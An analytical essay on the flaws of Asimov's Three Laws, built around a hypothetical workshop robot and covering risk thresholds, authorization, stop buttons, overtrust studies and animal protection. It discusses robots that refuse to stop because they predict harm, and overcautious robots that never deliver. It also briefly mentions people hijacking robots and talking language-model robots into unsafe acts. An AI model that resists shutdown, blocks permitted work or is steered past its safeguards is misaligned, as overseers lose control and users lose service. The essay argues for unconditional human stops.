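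Clarke recounts how, in Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches up a girl called Gloria to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Robbie accepts a slight but certain harm to prevent a terrible and likely one. A robot that compared only the probabilities of harm, and not the severity, would leave Gloria where she was even if the tractor had a 95 per cent chance of hitting her, because snatching her up was certain to harm her. Clarke finds Asimov's stories inconsistent about how to weigh a probable minor harm to one person against an unlikely but serious harm to another.

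Overprotection can also deprive people of control over the machine. In another story Clarke discusses, a robot keeps humans out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam more steadily than they can. The workshop robot might calculate that an abrupt stop could make it drop a casting, and so keep the workers away from its stop button. If the calculation were wrong, the workers could not use the button to correct the robot.

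### "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov tried the obvious remedy, removing the inaction clause, in "Little Lost Robot", which SF Encyclopedia dates to March 1947. People at a research station, Hyper Base, must work near radiation for short periods. According to CliffsNotes, they take precautions and have had no fatal accidents, but the robots can't distinguish degrees of harm. Whenever someone is exposed, the nearest robot tries to drag him out and the radiation destroys it. As LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot* explains, nobody can convince the robots that the men are safe.

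Under strict priority, the robots are right. Radiation makes harm to the worker more likely, perhaps only very slightly, while the robot's own destruction falls under the Third Law and so carries no weight against that risk. Officials at the station secretly obtain 12 robots whose First Law is reduced to its first half: no robot may harm a human being. These robots can stand beside an exposed worker and let him finish his job.

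Then a physicist loses his temper and tells one of the robots to get lost. It obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking robots, as Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* describes. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, immediately recommends scrapping all of them, according to TV Tropes' *Little Lost Robot*.

As Clarke describes, she is alarmed because such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person. Letting go would not break the shortened law, because the robot is fast and strong enough to catch the weight in time. But once the weight is falling, the robot could let it kill the person, because the law now allows inaction.

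A robot without the First Law's inaction clause could let a worker be injured without any malice. Suppose the robot rests a casting on the edge of a workshop bench and is about to push it back when the supervisor calls it to the other end of the room. The casting starts to slide towards a worker's foot. The inaction clause would require the robot to catch it. A robot without the clause would obey the supervisor and leave, because gravity would be causing the injury, not the robot.

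The designers could replace the clause with a narrower duty to control any hazard the robot has created until the hazard is gone. The robot would then have to catch the casting, but could leave the worker to lift his own loads and ride his motorcycle home. The designers would still have to decide which hazards the robot has created. If it delivers parts faster than the workers can use them, it may be partly responsible for the pile that someone later has to move. The designers would also have to count a failure to brake as an action. Otherwise, a robot whose arm was already swinging could let it hit someone without breaking the ban on injuring people.

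The clause's removal is also hard to detect from outside. An inspector who pushes a dummy arm towards the robot will see the same result with or without the clause, because in both cases the robot must avoid hitting the arm. To tell the difference, she has to stage an accident that the robot didn't cause and see whether the robot helps. Clarke takes the story as evidence that implementing only part of the laws is risky and that people need ways to audit robots.

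Despite these costs, others have made the same change. One faction's robots in Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels lack the clause, according to SF Encyclopedia, and so do the rules of AutoRT, a real system that uses language models to direct robots. Omitting the clause is probably right for a machine that carries parts, as long as its designers add a duty to control its own hazards. But this solves only the problem of interference, and the robot still waits forever because waiting has the lower risk.

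### A threshold of acceptable risk

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) argues that theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others run into problems when it is uncertain whether a reason applies. They may become irrelevant to decisions, make absurd demands, or allow each of two acts but not both together. If the First Law covers only harm that is certain, it becomes irrelevant, since the robot's deliveries are never certain to hurt anyone. If it covers every chance of harm, it makes absurd demands, as in the delivery and casting cases. Designers might hope to avoid both problems by having the robot ignore risks below a certain level.

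At a risk threshold of 5 in a million, the First Law permits both delivering the part and waiting, so the Second Law decides and the robot delivers. The worker's lifting carries a risk of 20 in a million, which is still above the threshold, so under the inaction clause the robot continues to take castings away from him. A threshold of 50 in a million would stop this, but it would also allow the robot to drive much more dangerously than it does now. The threshold largely determines how the robot behaves, and Asimov's laws don't supply it. Somebody else has to choose it, as the committees that write standards for shared workspaces do.

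Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the choice with an agent whose shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe area. Under strict priority, the agent goes all the way round. With a threshold above zero, it may cross part of the area, and a higher threshold lets it cross more. In a workshop, allowing this might be sensible if the unsafe area were a wet floor, but not if it were the space in front of an open furnace.

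A threshold can also be set relative to the best available option. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering*, a paper on sorting data into groups, let the higher-priority objective fall short of its best value by a set proportion, which they call slack. In the workshop, the lowest risk is 0.9 in a million. The robot delivers if the slack is 20 per cent, which puts the limit at 1.08 in a million, but waits if it is 10 per cent, which puts the limit at 0.99.

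Slack works better than a fixed threshold in an emergency. If a fire makes every option riskier than 500 in a million, a threshold of 5 in a million rules out all of them, but slack still allows the safest option and those close to it in risk. Proportional slack fails when one option carries no risk, because 20 per cent of zero is zero. The robot must then reject every option that carries any risk, as it would under strict priority.

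Huemer's remaining problem is that small risks add up. Suppose each delivery has a 4 in a million risk of injuring someone, which is below a threshold of 5 in a million. Two deliveries together have a risk of about 8 in a million, which is above it. If the threshold applies to each delivery, the robot is allowed to make 50,000 a year and injure someone about every five years. If it applies to a whole day, the robot has to stop after the first delivery. Designers must therefore decide both how much risk is acceptable and over what period.

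Philosophers have defended strict priorities against such criticism. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends moral constraints under uncertainty and shows that critics have failed to distinguish several different kinds of theory. A defender can also say that people may ignore sufficiently tiny risks. These replies may work for a moral theory, since people can judge for themselves which risks are tiny enough to ignore, but they don't help an engineer who has to set that threshold as a number.

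### Weighing the laws against each other: "Runaround"

The other repair is to give up strict priority and weigh the laws against each other. Asimov's robots do this in "Runaround". Two men on Mercury need selenium for their life support and send a robot called Speedy to fetch it from a pool. They word the order casually, and Speedy's makers have strengthened his Third Law because he was expensive to build. As he approaches an unexpected danger at the pool, his drive to protect himself grows until it exactly balances the order, and he circles the pool. Clarke compares him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay.

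A simple model reproduces the deadlock. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *O*, and let the danger push him away with strength *k*/*r*, where *r* is his distance from its source and *k* measures how strongly he responds to danger. The two are equal when

*O* = *k*/*r*, which gives *r* = *k*/*O*.

If *k* = 100 and *O* = 2, with distances in metres, Speedy stops approaching at 50 metres. He moves back in if he is further out than that, because the order is stronger there, and retreats if he is closer, because the danger is stronger. The balance is therefore stable, and a small disturbance won't free him. Neither force acts sideways, so he can still run round the circle.

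In the formula, doubling the strength of the order halves the radius to 25 metres, so a sufficiently urgent order would get Speedy to the edge of the pool. Doubling his response to danger increases the radius to 100 metres. In the story, the men try to drive him back by putting acid in his path, but he finds a new equilibrium. They free him only when one of them walks out into the deadly heat, because the First Law overrides the other two.

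Under the laws as printed, Speedy would not have got stuck. Obedience ranks above self-protection, so he would have gone straight to the selenium and perhaps destroyed himself. He gets stuck because he balances the order against the danger at every step. A robot that compared complete plans would either go for the selenium or stay at the base, since running in circles exposes it to danger without fetching anything.

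Comparing complete plans still requires a weight. Shakerinava and colleagues write this method as minimising a cost plus a weight λ times the risk. Suppose that in the workshop one act of disobedience costs 1 and an injury costs λ. Ignoring damage to the robot, the totals are:

| Option | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Deliver when ordered | 0.000001 λ |
| Wait when ordered to deliver | 0.0000009 λ + 1 |
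| Leave the casting to the worker | 0.00002 λ |
| Take the casting against his wishes | 0.000001 λ + 1 |

Let λ be the number of acts of disobedience that count as much as one injury. The robot delivers as long as λ is below ten million, but it leaves the worker's casting alone only if λ is below about 53,000. At a λ of one million, it delivers but still takes the casting. Weighing injuries against disobedience can therefore produce a useful robot that also respects people's choices, provided that its designers give injuries a fairly low weight.

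Many people will find it offensive to weigh injuries against orders, and doing so removes the guarantee that no order can justify injuring someone. With λ at 50,000, a robot that gave an urgent order a weight of 60,000 would injure someone to carry it out. Designers can prevent this by capping the weight of orders or by forbidding some actions altogether, but the laws contain neither rule.

In his later novels, Asimov also changed how the laws apply. Clarke quotes passages in which the Third Law is stronger on some worlds than on others, harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, and a robot may injure one person to save several. With these changes the laws give more sensible results, but someone who knows only their wording can no longer predict what a robot will do.

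### Clarke's extended laws

If three laws are too few, adding more might help. Clarke worked out which further laws Asimov's robots seem to follow and combined them with the four that Asimov had stated:

| Law | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | The robot may act only if the laws govern its actions | A fault could leave a robot running without them |
| Law Zero | Protect humanity | Asimov's own addition |
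| Law One | Protect individual people | The original First Law |
| Law Two | Obey people, then obey robots of higher rank | One robot may supervise others |
| Law Three | Protect robots of higher rank, then protect itself | Robots may depend on their supervisor |
| Law Four | Do the job it was programmed for | Nobody wants to give an order for every task |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in making a robot that is exempt from the laws | Robots may design and build robots |

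Clarke concluded that even this set would not always ensure appropriate behaviour, and that the added complexity would worsen existing problems and create new ones. The number of possible conflicts supports this conclusion. Three laws form three pairs that can conflict. The extended set has nine rules if we count the two halves of Law Two and Law Three separately, and nine rules form 36 pairs.

A strict ranking would in theory resolve all these conflicts, but it would also make most of the new laws useless. Law Four requires a robot to do its job, but it ranks below the law against harm. The robot that never delivers would therefore consider Law Four only when delivering and waiting were equally risky, and it would keep waiting.

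If a Zeroth Law protecting humanity is ranked strictly above the First Law, even a remote chance that an action will affect humanity outweighs the certain death of the person in front of the robot. One of Asimov's robots objects that "the First Law deals with specific individuals and certainties", whereas the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities. Clarke replies that harm to individuals also involves probabilities, and that Asimov ignores this for the sake of the story.

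The Meta-Law is more useful to an engineer, because a machine can satisfy a version of it exactly. The workshop's designers could require the robot to lock its motors whenever its safety controller stops responding, and an inspector could unplug the controller to see whether the motors lock. This is a reason to doubt Clarke's broadest conclusion, that Asimov's stories show rules can't reliably constrain robots. The motor-lock rule requires no judgement from the robot, unlike the laws in the stories, which leave almost everything to its judgement.

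## Trust: whom the robot should obey and when people should rely on it

Even a robot that weighed risks sensibly would need to know whose orders to follow, and the people around it would need to know how far to rely on it. The objection from trust combines three complaints about the laws. The Second Law lets anyone command the robot. The First Law blocks only the harms that the robot foresees, so someone could use a series of harmless-looking orders to make it injure a person. Promising people that a robot cannot hurt them encourages them to rely on it too much.

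### Anyone can give orders

The complaint about authority has three premises:

1. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings and does not rank them.
2. Some of the people who can speak to the robot have no right to direct it.
3. The First Law cancels an order only if obeying it would lead to a human being coming to harm, and many damaging orders injure nobody.

In the workshop, a visitor might tell the robot to bring him a finished pump to photograph, and an assembler would have to wait for her parts. An intruder could order the robot at night to load forty pumps into a van. The Second Law would require the robot to obey him unless its designers had counted theft as harm.

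Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, found the same gap when they rewrote the laws as duties for AI developers. They tested the laws on an algorithm that recommends content online. The developer would have to make it obey humans, but the Second Law does not specify whether that means her or the users. Hedlund and Persson also point out that hackers are good at concealing what they do, so the First Law's override of harmful orders may not stop them. They therefore changed the Second Law to require obedience only to "authorised humans", drawing on the roboticists Robin Murphy and David Woods, who had proposed that robots respond to people according to their roles.

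In the workshop, the permissions might look like this:

| Person | Change the robot's task | Call the robot over | Stop it | Restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assembler | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visitor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unidentified voice | No | No | Yes | No |

The robot then needs a way to tell these people apart. Hedlund and Persson treat this as a mainly technical problem and leave it to the developer. A recording can imitate the supervisor's voice, and anyone can borrow a badge. The designers could require a badge and a code to change the task, which happens twice a day, but only a badge to call the robot over, which happens fifty times. If they required the code every time, somebody would soon write it where others could see it. Nobody can test whether a robot obeys "human beings" in the right way, but an inspector can test this system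 by trying to command the robot with the wrong badge.

Authentication shows who gave an order, but not whether the order is wise or honest. The supervisor may be tired, or may be stealing the pumps herself. Attackers can also bypass the check. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) cites demonstrations in which researchers took control of commercial robots, including home robots and a surgical robot. People have also persuaded robots that run on language models to do unsafe things.

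A permission table can also be too strict. Suppose the gripper closes on the visitor's sleeve and she shouts at the robot to let go. She isn't allowed to give that order, and stopping the arm won't free her. A release lever on the gripper that anyone can pull would free her without the robot having to decide whether she has authority.

### Harmless orders that add up to an injury

A robot can apply the First Law only to consequences it can predict, so someone who controls what it knows can get around the law. The poisoned arrow in *The Naked Sun* is an example, because neither of the two robots involved knows about the poison.

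The trick can also work with a single robot. On Monday evening, somebody tells the workshop robot to take the bolts out of a wall shelf, saying that a fitter will replace the bracket before anyone arrives. On Tuesday, the same person tells it to stack castings on the shelf. Removing the bolts from an empty shelf endangers hardly anyone, and the same is true of loading a sound one. But if no fitter came, the shelf may collapse on a worker.

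Suppose the castings injure someone with a probability of 1 in 5 if the bolts are missing and 1 in a million if they are in place. If the robot thinks the bolts are missing with probability *q*, it estimates the risk as

*h* = 0.2*q* + 0.000001(1 − *q*).

A robot that believes the story about the fitter sets *q* to zero and obeys. With a risk threshold of 5 in a million, it would refuse if *q* were above about 1 in 50,000. But a robot that refused on such slight suspicion would refuse to load almost any shelf, because it could seldom be that sure the bolts were sound. It would do better to check the bolts, if it knew which of the many things in the room to check.

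The designers could have the robot record everything it alters and share the record with other robots on the site. The robot would then have a reason to look under the shelf on Tuesday. An attacker could avoid the record by taking out the bolts himself and leaving only the castings to the robot. A more reliable defence is to build a robot that can't undo bolts, since it only needs to carry parts. This doesn't depend on the robot predicting anything, but the attacker could still do part of the job by hand.

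The complaint applies to any rule that relies on the robot's predictions, not just Asimov's laws. It also applies to human staff, since a courier can deliver a bomb without knowing it. The First Law therefore can't be the only protection against malicious orders, but it would still have some value. A driver can steer a forklift into a person, whereas an attacker using a robot that refuses openly harmful orders would have to plan and lie, and would probably leave traces.

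### The stop button

Refusing harmful orders becomes a problem when the order is to stop. Pressing the stop button gives the robot an order under the Second Law, and the First Law takes priority over the Second. If the robot predicts that stopping would increase someone's risk of harm, it has to keep moving.

Sometimes the robot would be right that stopping is dangerous. If the button cut the power to the gripper while it held a casting above a bench, the casting could fall on someone's hand. A robot that balances on two legs may topple when its motors stop. A worker who presses the button in a panic may not have thought of these dangers.

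Suppose the workers press the stop button 1,000 times. In 980 cases the robot predicts no extra danger from stopping, so it stops. In 15 cases it correctly predicts that stopping would be more dangerous. In the remaining five it makes the same prediction but is wrong, because it has failed to detect somebody's hand. A robot that follows the laws would carry on in all 20 of the last cases and be right in 15 of them, while a robot with an unconditional stop would be right in only five.

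The laws do better on those numbers alone, but designers can deal with most of the 15 cases in advance. They know the arm may be holding something heavy, so they can fit a gripper that stays closed without power and brakes that hold the arm up. They can't prepare for the other five in the same way, because those come from faults that nobody has found yet. The same fault may also cause both the danger and the refusal to stop. If a dirty camera makes the robot miss the hand, the robot will calculate that nobody is near the arm.

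A defender of the laws could reply that a sensible robot would treat the pressed button as evidence that it had missed something, raise its estimate of the danger, and usually stop. But the size of that increase would depend on how reliable the robot rated the worker, and the faulty software might get that wrong too. An inspector would have to test how the robot rates the workers' reliability as well as testing the button. If the robot always stopped, a simple switch would do the same job and be much easier to check.

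Safety engineers therefore want a stop that works whatever the robot calculates. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes a more general version of this idea, called run time assurance. Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely, so they add a much simpler monitor that they fully understand. The monitor checks the controller's output and changes any command that would break a safety limit.

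The paper's main example is a system on American F-16 fighters that prevents collisions with the ground. If the aircraft is about to crash, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply. It has been in the fleet since 2014 and, according to the paper, has saved 13 pilots. The engineers give final authority to the part that does one simple thing and that they can test, even if it overrides a person, as it does here. In the workshop, that part is the stop button.

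The designers of the F-16 system also ranked its requirements differently from Asimov. It must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and then prevent collisions. Asimov's First Law puts preventing harm on the same level as not causing it, and ranks both above what people want. The F-16 system can put prevention last because it waits until a human pilot would already have acted. It therefore hardly ever takes control from a pilot who still has a plan.

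### Whether the repaired Second Law is still Asimov's

With these repairs, the Second Law would become three rules for the workshop robot:

- It stops when anyone presses the button, whatever it predicts.
- It obeys other orders only from people who have authority to give them.
- It refuses an order, even from the supervisor, if it predicts too high a risk of injury.

The rule about authority is compatible with Asimov's law, because one could read it as defining whose orders count, and Asimov himself spoke of "qualified personnel". The rule leaves most of that definition to the permission table, but every version of the law needs something similar. The rule about refusal adds a threshold to the law's original exception.

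The unconditional stop is a bigger change, because it puts a human command above the robot's own judgement about harm. Asimov's ranking would have to change even if pressing the button counted as cutting the power rather than giving an order, and the laws applied only to a running robot. The First Law would still have the running robot keep people away from a button it thought dangerous. The designers would have to forbid that, and the ban would have to outrank the First Law. The repaired robot would keep much of what Asimov wanted, but it would no longer follow his laws in the order he gave them.

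### Relying on the robot too much

One objection to Asimov's laws is that they encourage people to rely on robots too much. A working robot always carries some risk. If workers hear that it has a built-in law against hurting people, they will probably believe it is safer than it is. People who believe this take fewer precautions, so some get hurt who would otherwise have stepped aside.

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when people rely on a machine only as far as its actual abilities justify. Overtrust means relying on it for things it does badly, and undertrust means not using it for things it does well.

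Let *m* be the probability that the robot fails to notice a person in its path, and *w* the probability that she then gets out of the way. The probability that it hits her is

*m*(1 − *w*).

A safer robot can cause more injuries if people trust it too much. Suppose a robot fails to detect a worker in its path once in 10,000 encounters. If she is watchful and steps aside 99 times out of 100, it hits her once in a million encounters. If she has stopped watching and steps aside only half the time, it hits her once in 20,000. A better robot that fails to detect people a tenth as often would hit the inattentive worker once in 200,000 encounters, five times as often as the original robot hits the watchful one.

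According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, the first official investigation of a death caused by a self-driving vehicle found that automation complacency was a major factor. Automation complacency is a form of overtrust in which people stop paying attention to a machine they are supposed to be watching.

No experiment seems to have tested whether telling people about Asimov's laws makes them less careful, but Booth and colleagues tested whether a robot's apparent purpose affects how people treat it. They placed a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of Harvard student residences, where signs warned against letting strangers in. A hidden operator had the robot ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of a fictional delivery company, 16 of 21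 did.

Groups were much more willing to help: 10 of 14 admitted the plain robot and 8 of 10 admitted the one with cookies. The samples are small, but for people on their own, the difference between the two robots was large and statistically significant. A claim about what a robot is for can evidently make people less cautious, and a claim that it can't hurt anyone might do the same.

The experiment also shows how the complaints about authority and overreliance can combine. A robot that obeys anyone is more dangerous among people who will do what a robot asks. For example, an intruder who can't get through a locked door could order the workshop robot to go there and ask someone to open it.

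### Following a robot that has already failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Participants first followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. For some of them, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and made it go round in circles. While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in through.

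*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) counts 42 volunteers, apparently because it includes some follow-up trials. In one follow-up trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

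All 26 people followed the robot, but only 13 had seen it fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after such a failure, a group of 13 would have no refusals about one time in eighteen. It is also unclear why people followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers considered, including that participants knew they weren't in danger or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

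In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) at the University of Hertfordshire had 40 participants each arrive at a house for lunch with a friend, who was out, and meet the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it drove the wrong way and carried out their choices incorrectly. It then asked participants to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it supplied.

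Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as likely to do what it asked. Their compliance depended more on whether they could undo the result. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4 per cent of participants followed the robot's instructions. No whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage, but 143 of 160 requests does, so the figure is probably the share of requests followed.

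*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), a second paper on the experiment by the same researchers, examines how participants explained their behaviour. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without much thought, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, which suggests that they trusted the university more than the robot. People in a workshop might similarly obey a robot because they assume it is passing on the supervisor's wishes.

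These experiments show that people will follow a faulty robot's suggestions, but they do not show that people will put a hand in its path. The Hertfordshire researchers acknowledge this difficulty. One of their reviewers objected that trust requires something to be at stake, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve a risky experiment. Participants may also feel safe in any university-approved study, however alarming the robot looks.

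### Trust at work

In 2023, Gizmodo reported on an experiment that came closer to factory work. People inspected circuit boards for defects, and some believed that a robot called Panda had already checked them. Those people spent about as long on the boards as people who worked alone and felt just as responsible, but they found fewer defects. They also thought they had done well. Workers who stop looking out for a robot may likewise not realize they have stopped, so asking them whether they are careful may not reveal the problem.

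Trust also changes with the work. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people who built pyramids with a robot trusted it more when the task demanded a lot of mental effort. If this holds in a workshop, the assemblers will watch the robot least when an urgent order keeps them busy, which may be when it is moving most.

Some workplace evidence suggests the opposite. In *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gorny and Schäfer (2025) had workers in a realistic production setting decide whether to pass components to a coworker, who was either another person or an industrial robot, and found strong evidence of what they call robot aversion. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the fault, explained it or promised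 to do better. After several mistakes, their trust was hard to win back.

These findings are consistent with the ones on overtrust, because someone can dislike relying on a robot for output and still assume that it won't run into her. An employer therefore can't tell from a single trust score whether the workers are safe. In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) had 80 people assemble parts with a robot and measured trust and perceived safety separately, along with physiological responses. In the workshop, an employer would also want to record where people put their hands.

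### Teaching people what the robot cannot do

Telling people about a robot's limits may not be enough to prevent overreliance. UC Merced (2024) describes an experiment in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions and a robot sometimes disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random. The researchers told participants that it had limited abilities and might be wrong, but about two-thirds still let it change their minds.

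Experience seems to work better, at least when the failure happens at the right moment. In the Georgia Tech experiments, the robot's mistakes before the fire made no visible difference, but participants began to question it when it made obvious errors during the emergency. In workshop training, the supervisor could therefore cover the robot's camera and let it drive into a foam dummy while the assemblers watched, then repeat this with the dummy kneeling behind a pallet. During normal work, a lamp on the robot could warn people whenever its view was blocked.

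Too many warnings would cause a different problem. The aerospace paper notes that people switch off systems that raise too many false alarms, and one pilot thought a single mistake by a collision-avoidance system would be enough to make people switch it off. If the workshop lamp came on every few minutes for no reason, the assemblers would soon ignore it.

Training also won't help the visitor, who has had none and may be in the room for only ten minutes. The robot has to be safe enough around someone who trusts it far too much, perhaps by slowing down whenever an untrained person is near. To train the assemblers, the supervisor needs a list of what the robot fails to notice and how often, which somebody has to measure first. Telling the assemblers that the robot follows the First Law would give them none of this information.

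## Speciesism: whom the laws leave unprotected

The First Law protects only human beings, so if a visitor's guide dog lay down in the workshop aisle, the law would not require a robot to go round it for the dog's own sake. The laws would also do little for the robot if it could suffer, since they put its survival last. Critics describe both omissions as speciesism, but each needs a separate argument, because animals can suffer now and nobody has shown that a robot can.

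### What speciesism means

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, who is not the Singer quoted earlier on Asimov's laws, made it widely known. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson applied it to robots in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), which quotes Peter Singer's definition of speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against members of other species.

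Singer allows people to treat a dog and a person differently, as long as they give similar interests equal weight. A dog has no interest in choosing its employer, but its interest in keeping its paw out from under a wheel should count as much as a person's similar interest. A person may also lose more by dying than a dog does, because she had plans for the next ten years, so somebody who rescues her first is not necessarily a speciesist. Singer objects when people sacrifice the most important interests of another species for the most trivial interests of their own.

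Because the three laws have a strict order of priority, they require a robot to sacrifice an animal's life to carry out even a trivial order. Suppose the owner of a robotic lawnmower orders it to cut the grass a centimetre shorter, and doing so will kill a hedgehog. The Second Law requires the mower to obey, since none of the laws protects the hedgehog.

Robots are not a species, so Anderson stretches the term "speciesism" to include machines. The extension is reasonable, because if a machine could feel pain, ignoring that pain only because a machine felt it would be the mistake Singer describes. The machine would have moral status, meaning its interests would count for their own sake.

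### A dog and a cow

For animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many animals can suffer, so their interests count for their own sake.
2. People who specify a machine that will move among such animals should limit the harm it may do to them, at least where this costs little.
3. The three laws set no such limit, because they mention only human beings and the robot itself.

Someone who thinks one human life is worth any number of hedgehogs can still accept the second premise. A defender of the laws would do better to attack the third by arguing that the laws protect animals indirectly, through the people who care about them.

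This reply works fairly well for the guide dog. If the robot rolls over its paw, the dog's blind owner loses her guide for weeks and may walk into a machine, so the robot has to avoid the dog to protect her. But if a dog with no owner wanders in from the street, the robot no longer has that reason to avoid it, although the injury would hurt the dog just as much.

A dairy robot attaches suction cups to a cow's udder, often with nobody else in the barn. The farmer will set it to be gentle because sick cows give less milk. But if stronger suction saved a minute per cow and caused her pain without reducing the yield, he might order the robot to use it. The Second Law would then require the robot to obey, and the First Law would not forbid it because no human being would come to harm.

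The Third Law can make things worse for the cow. If she kicks at the robot's arm and nobody has given an order about kicking, the robot has to protect itself, even if that means pinning her leg against a rail and breaking it. Asimov ranked the robot's survival last, but it still takes priority over an animal's survival, which the laws don't mention.

### Robotic lawnmowers and hedgehogs

Hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, when a robotic mower may be running. The University of Oxford (2024) reports that many hedgehog rescue centres have noticed significantly more injuries from these machines. According to WildCRU, a wildlife research unit at Oxford, the concern had arisen in several European countries before the first tests, but nobody had rigorously measured the problem.

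The biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and her colleagues therefore ran collision tests with 18 models of mower and hedgehogs that had died at rescue centres, and reported the results in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021). They ran each model into hedgehogs of four weight classes, each in three positions, for 12 tests per model, and sorted the damage into six categories.

Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it. None detected young hedgehogs that weighed less than 200 grams and would still have depended on their mothers. Some models caused extensive damage to the bodies, while others consistently caused none.

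Twelve tests are enough to expose a very dangerous mower, but too few to show that a mower is safe. If a mower model had a one in ten chance of injuring a hedgehog in each test, independently of the others, it would still have about a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) of completing all 12 without an injury.

*Testing the impact of robotic lawn mowers on european hedgehogs* tested 19 models. All but one again had to touch the hedgehogs to detect them. Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be damaged, and height mattered more than other measures of size. It made no difference whether the bodies were frozen or thawed, which is some reassurance that their firmness did not distort the results.

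The two studies seem to conflict on which mowers to buy. According to Hedgehog Street, a British conservation campaign, the first study found that front-wheel drive, pivoting blades and skid plates made mowers much less harmful. The second study found that the technical features it examined did not affect the probability of injury. ScienceNordic notes that even in the first study, some mowers with pivoting blades damaged the bodies. A buyer therefore can't rely on a list of features and needs test results for the particular model.

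The researchers acknowledge that their first tests, which used dead hedgehogs, don't settle how dangerous the mowers are to living animals. A dead hedgehog cannot run away or curl up, and the researchers had not yet been able to study how live hedgehogs react to an approaching mower.

After the second study, researchers designed a standard test of how safe robotic mowers are for hedgehogs. Inspectors can repeat the test and compare the damage without agreeing on what a hedgehog's life is worth. A mower that failed it could still comply with all three laws, because none of them protects animals.

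### Why an order to spare animals is not enough

The owner could order the mower not to hurt animals. The Second Law would then require it to protect them, and Asimov's laws would need no amendment. This may be enough for the guide dog, since the supervisor can see the dog and tell the robot to keep away.

An order is useless when the robot can't carry it out. None of the mowers in the 2021 tests could detect a very young hedgehog, so an order to spare hedgehogs would not have protected one. The order might even do harm, because an owner who thinks she has solved the problem may stop checking the lawn. Only the manufacturer can fit a better sensor or a safer blade. The University of Oxford reports that Rasmussen wants manufacturers to use the standard test before they put a model on sale. Doing so would protect hedgehogs even in the gardens of people who have never thought about them.

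Other people can also cancel an order to spare a cat. A table of permissions would stop a teenager next door from sending the robot mower after the cat, but it wouldn't stop an owner who dislikes cats. And if swerving around the cat raised the risk to a person even slightly, the First Law would override the order to spare it.

Designers might instead add a law about animals, but under strict priority it would have no good place in the ranking. Let *a* be the probability that an animal comes to harm. If *a* ranks above obedience, the mower stays in its shed, for the same reason that the workshop robot never delivers. If *a* ranks below obedience, the mower follows the order to mow even if doing so kills the hedgehog.

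A limit would work better, such as requiring a mower to pass a set number of collision tests without injuring a hedgehog and to run only in daylight. Designers would also have to decide which animals the limit covers, since few owners want a mower to stop for every beetle. AutoRT's rules mention animals, but broad wording can cause trouble. For example, a program that checked a robot's actions flagged cutting an egg as a problem.

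### Anderson's argument from "The Bicentennial Man"

The objection about machines starts from a story Asimov published in 1976. Andrew is a household robot that follows the three laws and turns out to have a talent for carving wood. The family's youngest daughter, whom he calls Little Miss, helps him win the right to earn money from his work. He then asks a court for his freedom, and the judge grants it.

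Andrew still follows the laws after he is free. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. The laws require him to obey and forbid him to fight back. Little Miss's son arrives in time to save him. Much later, Andrew arranges for his brain to fail slowly, as a human brain does, and people finally accept him as human.

Anderson uses the story to argue that the three laws are an unsatisfactory basis for a robot's behaviour whether or not the robot has moral status.

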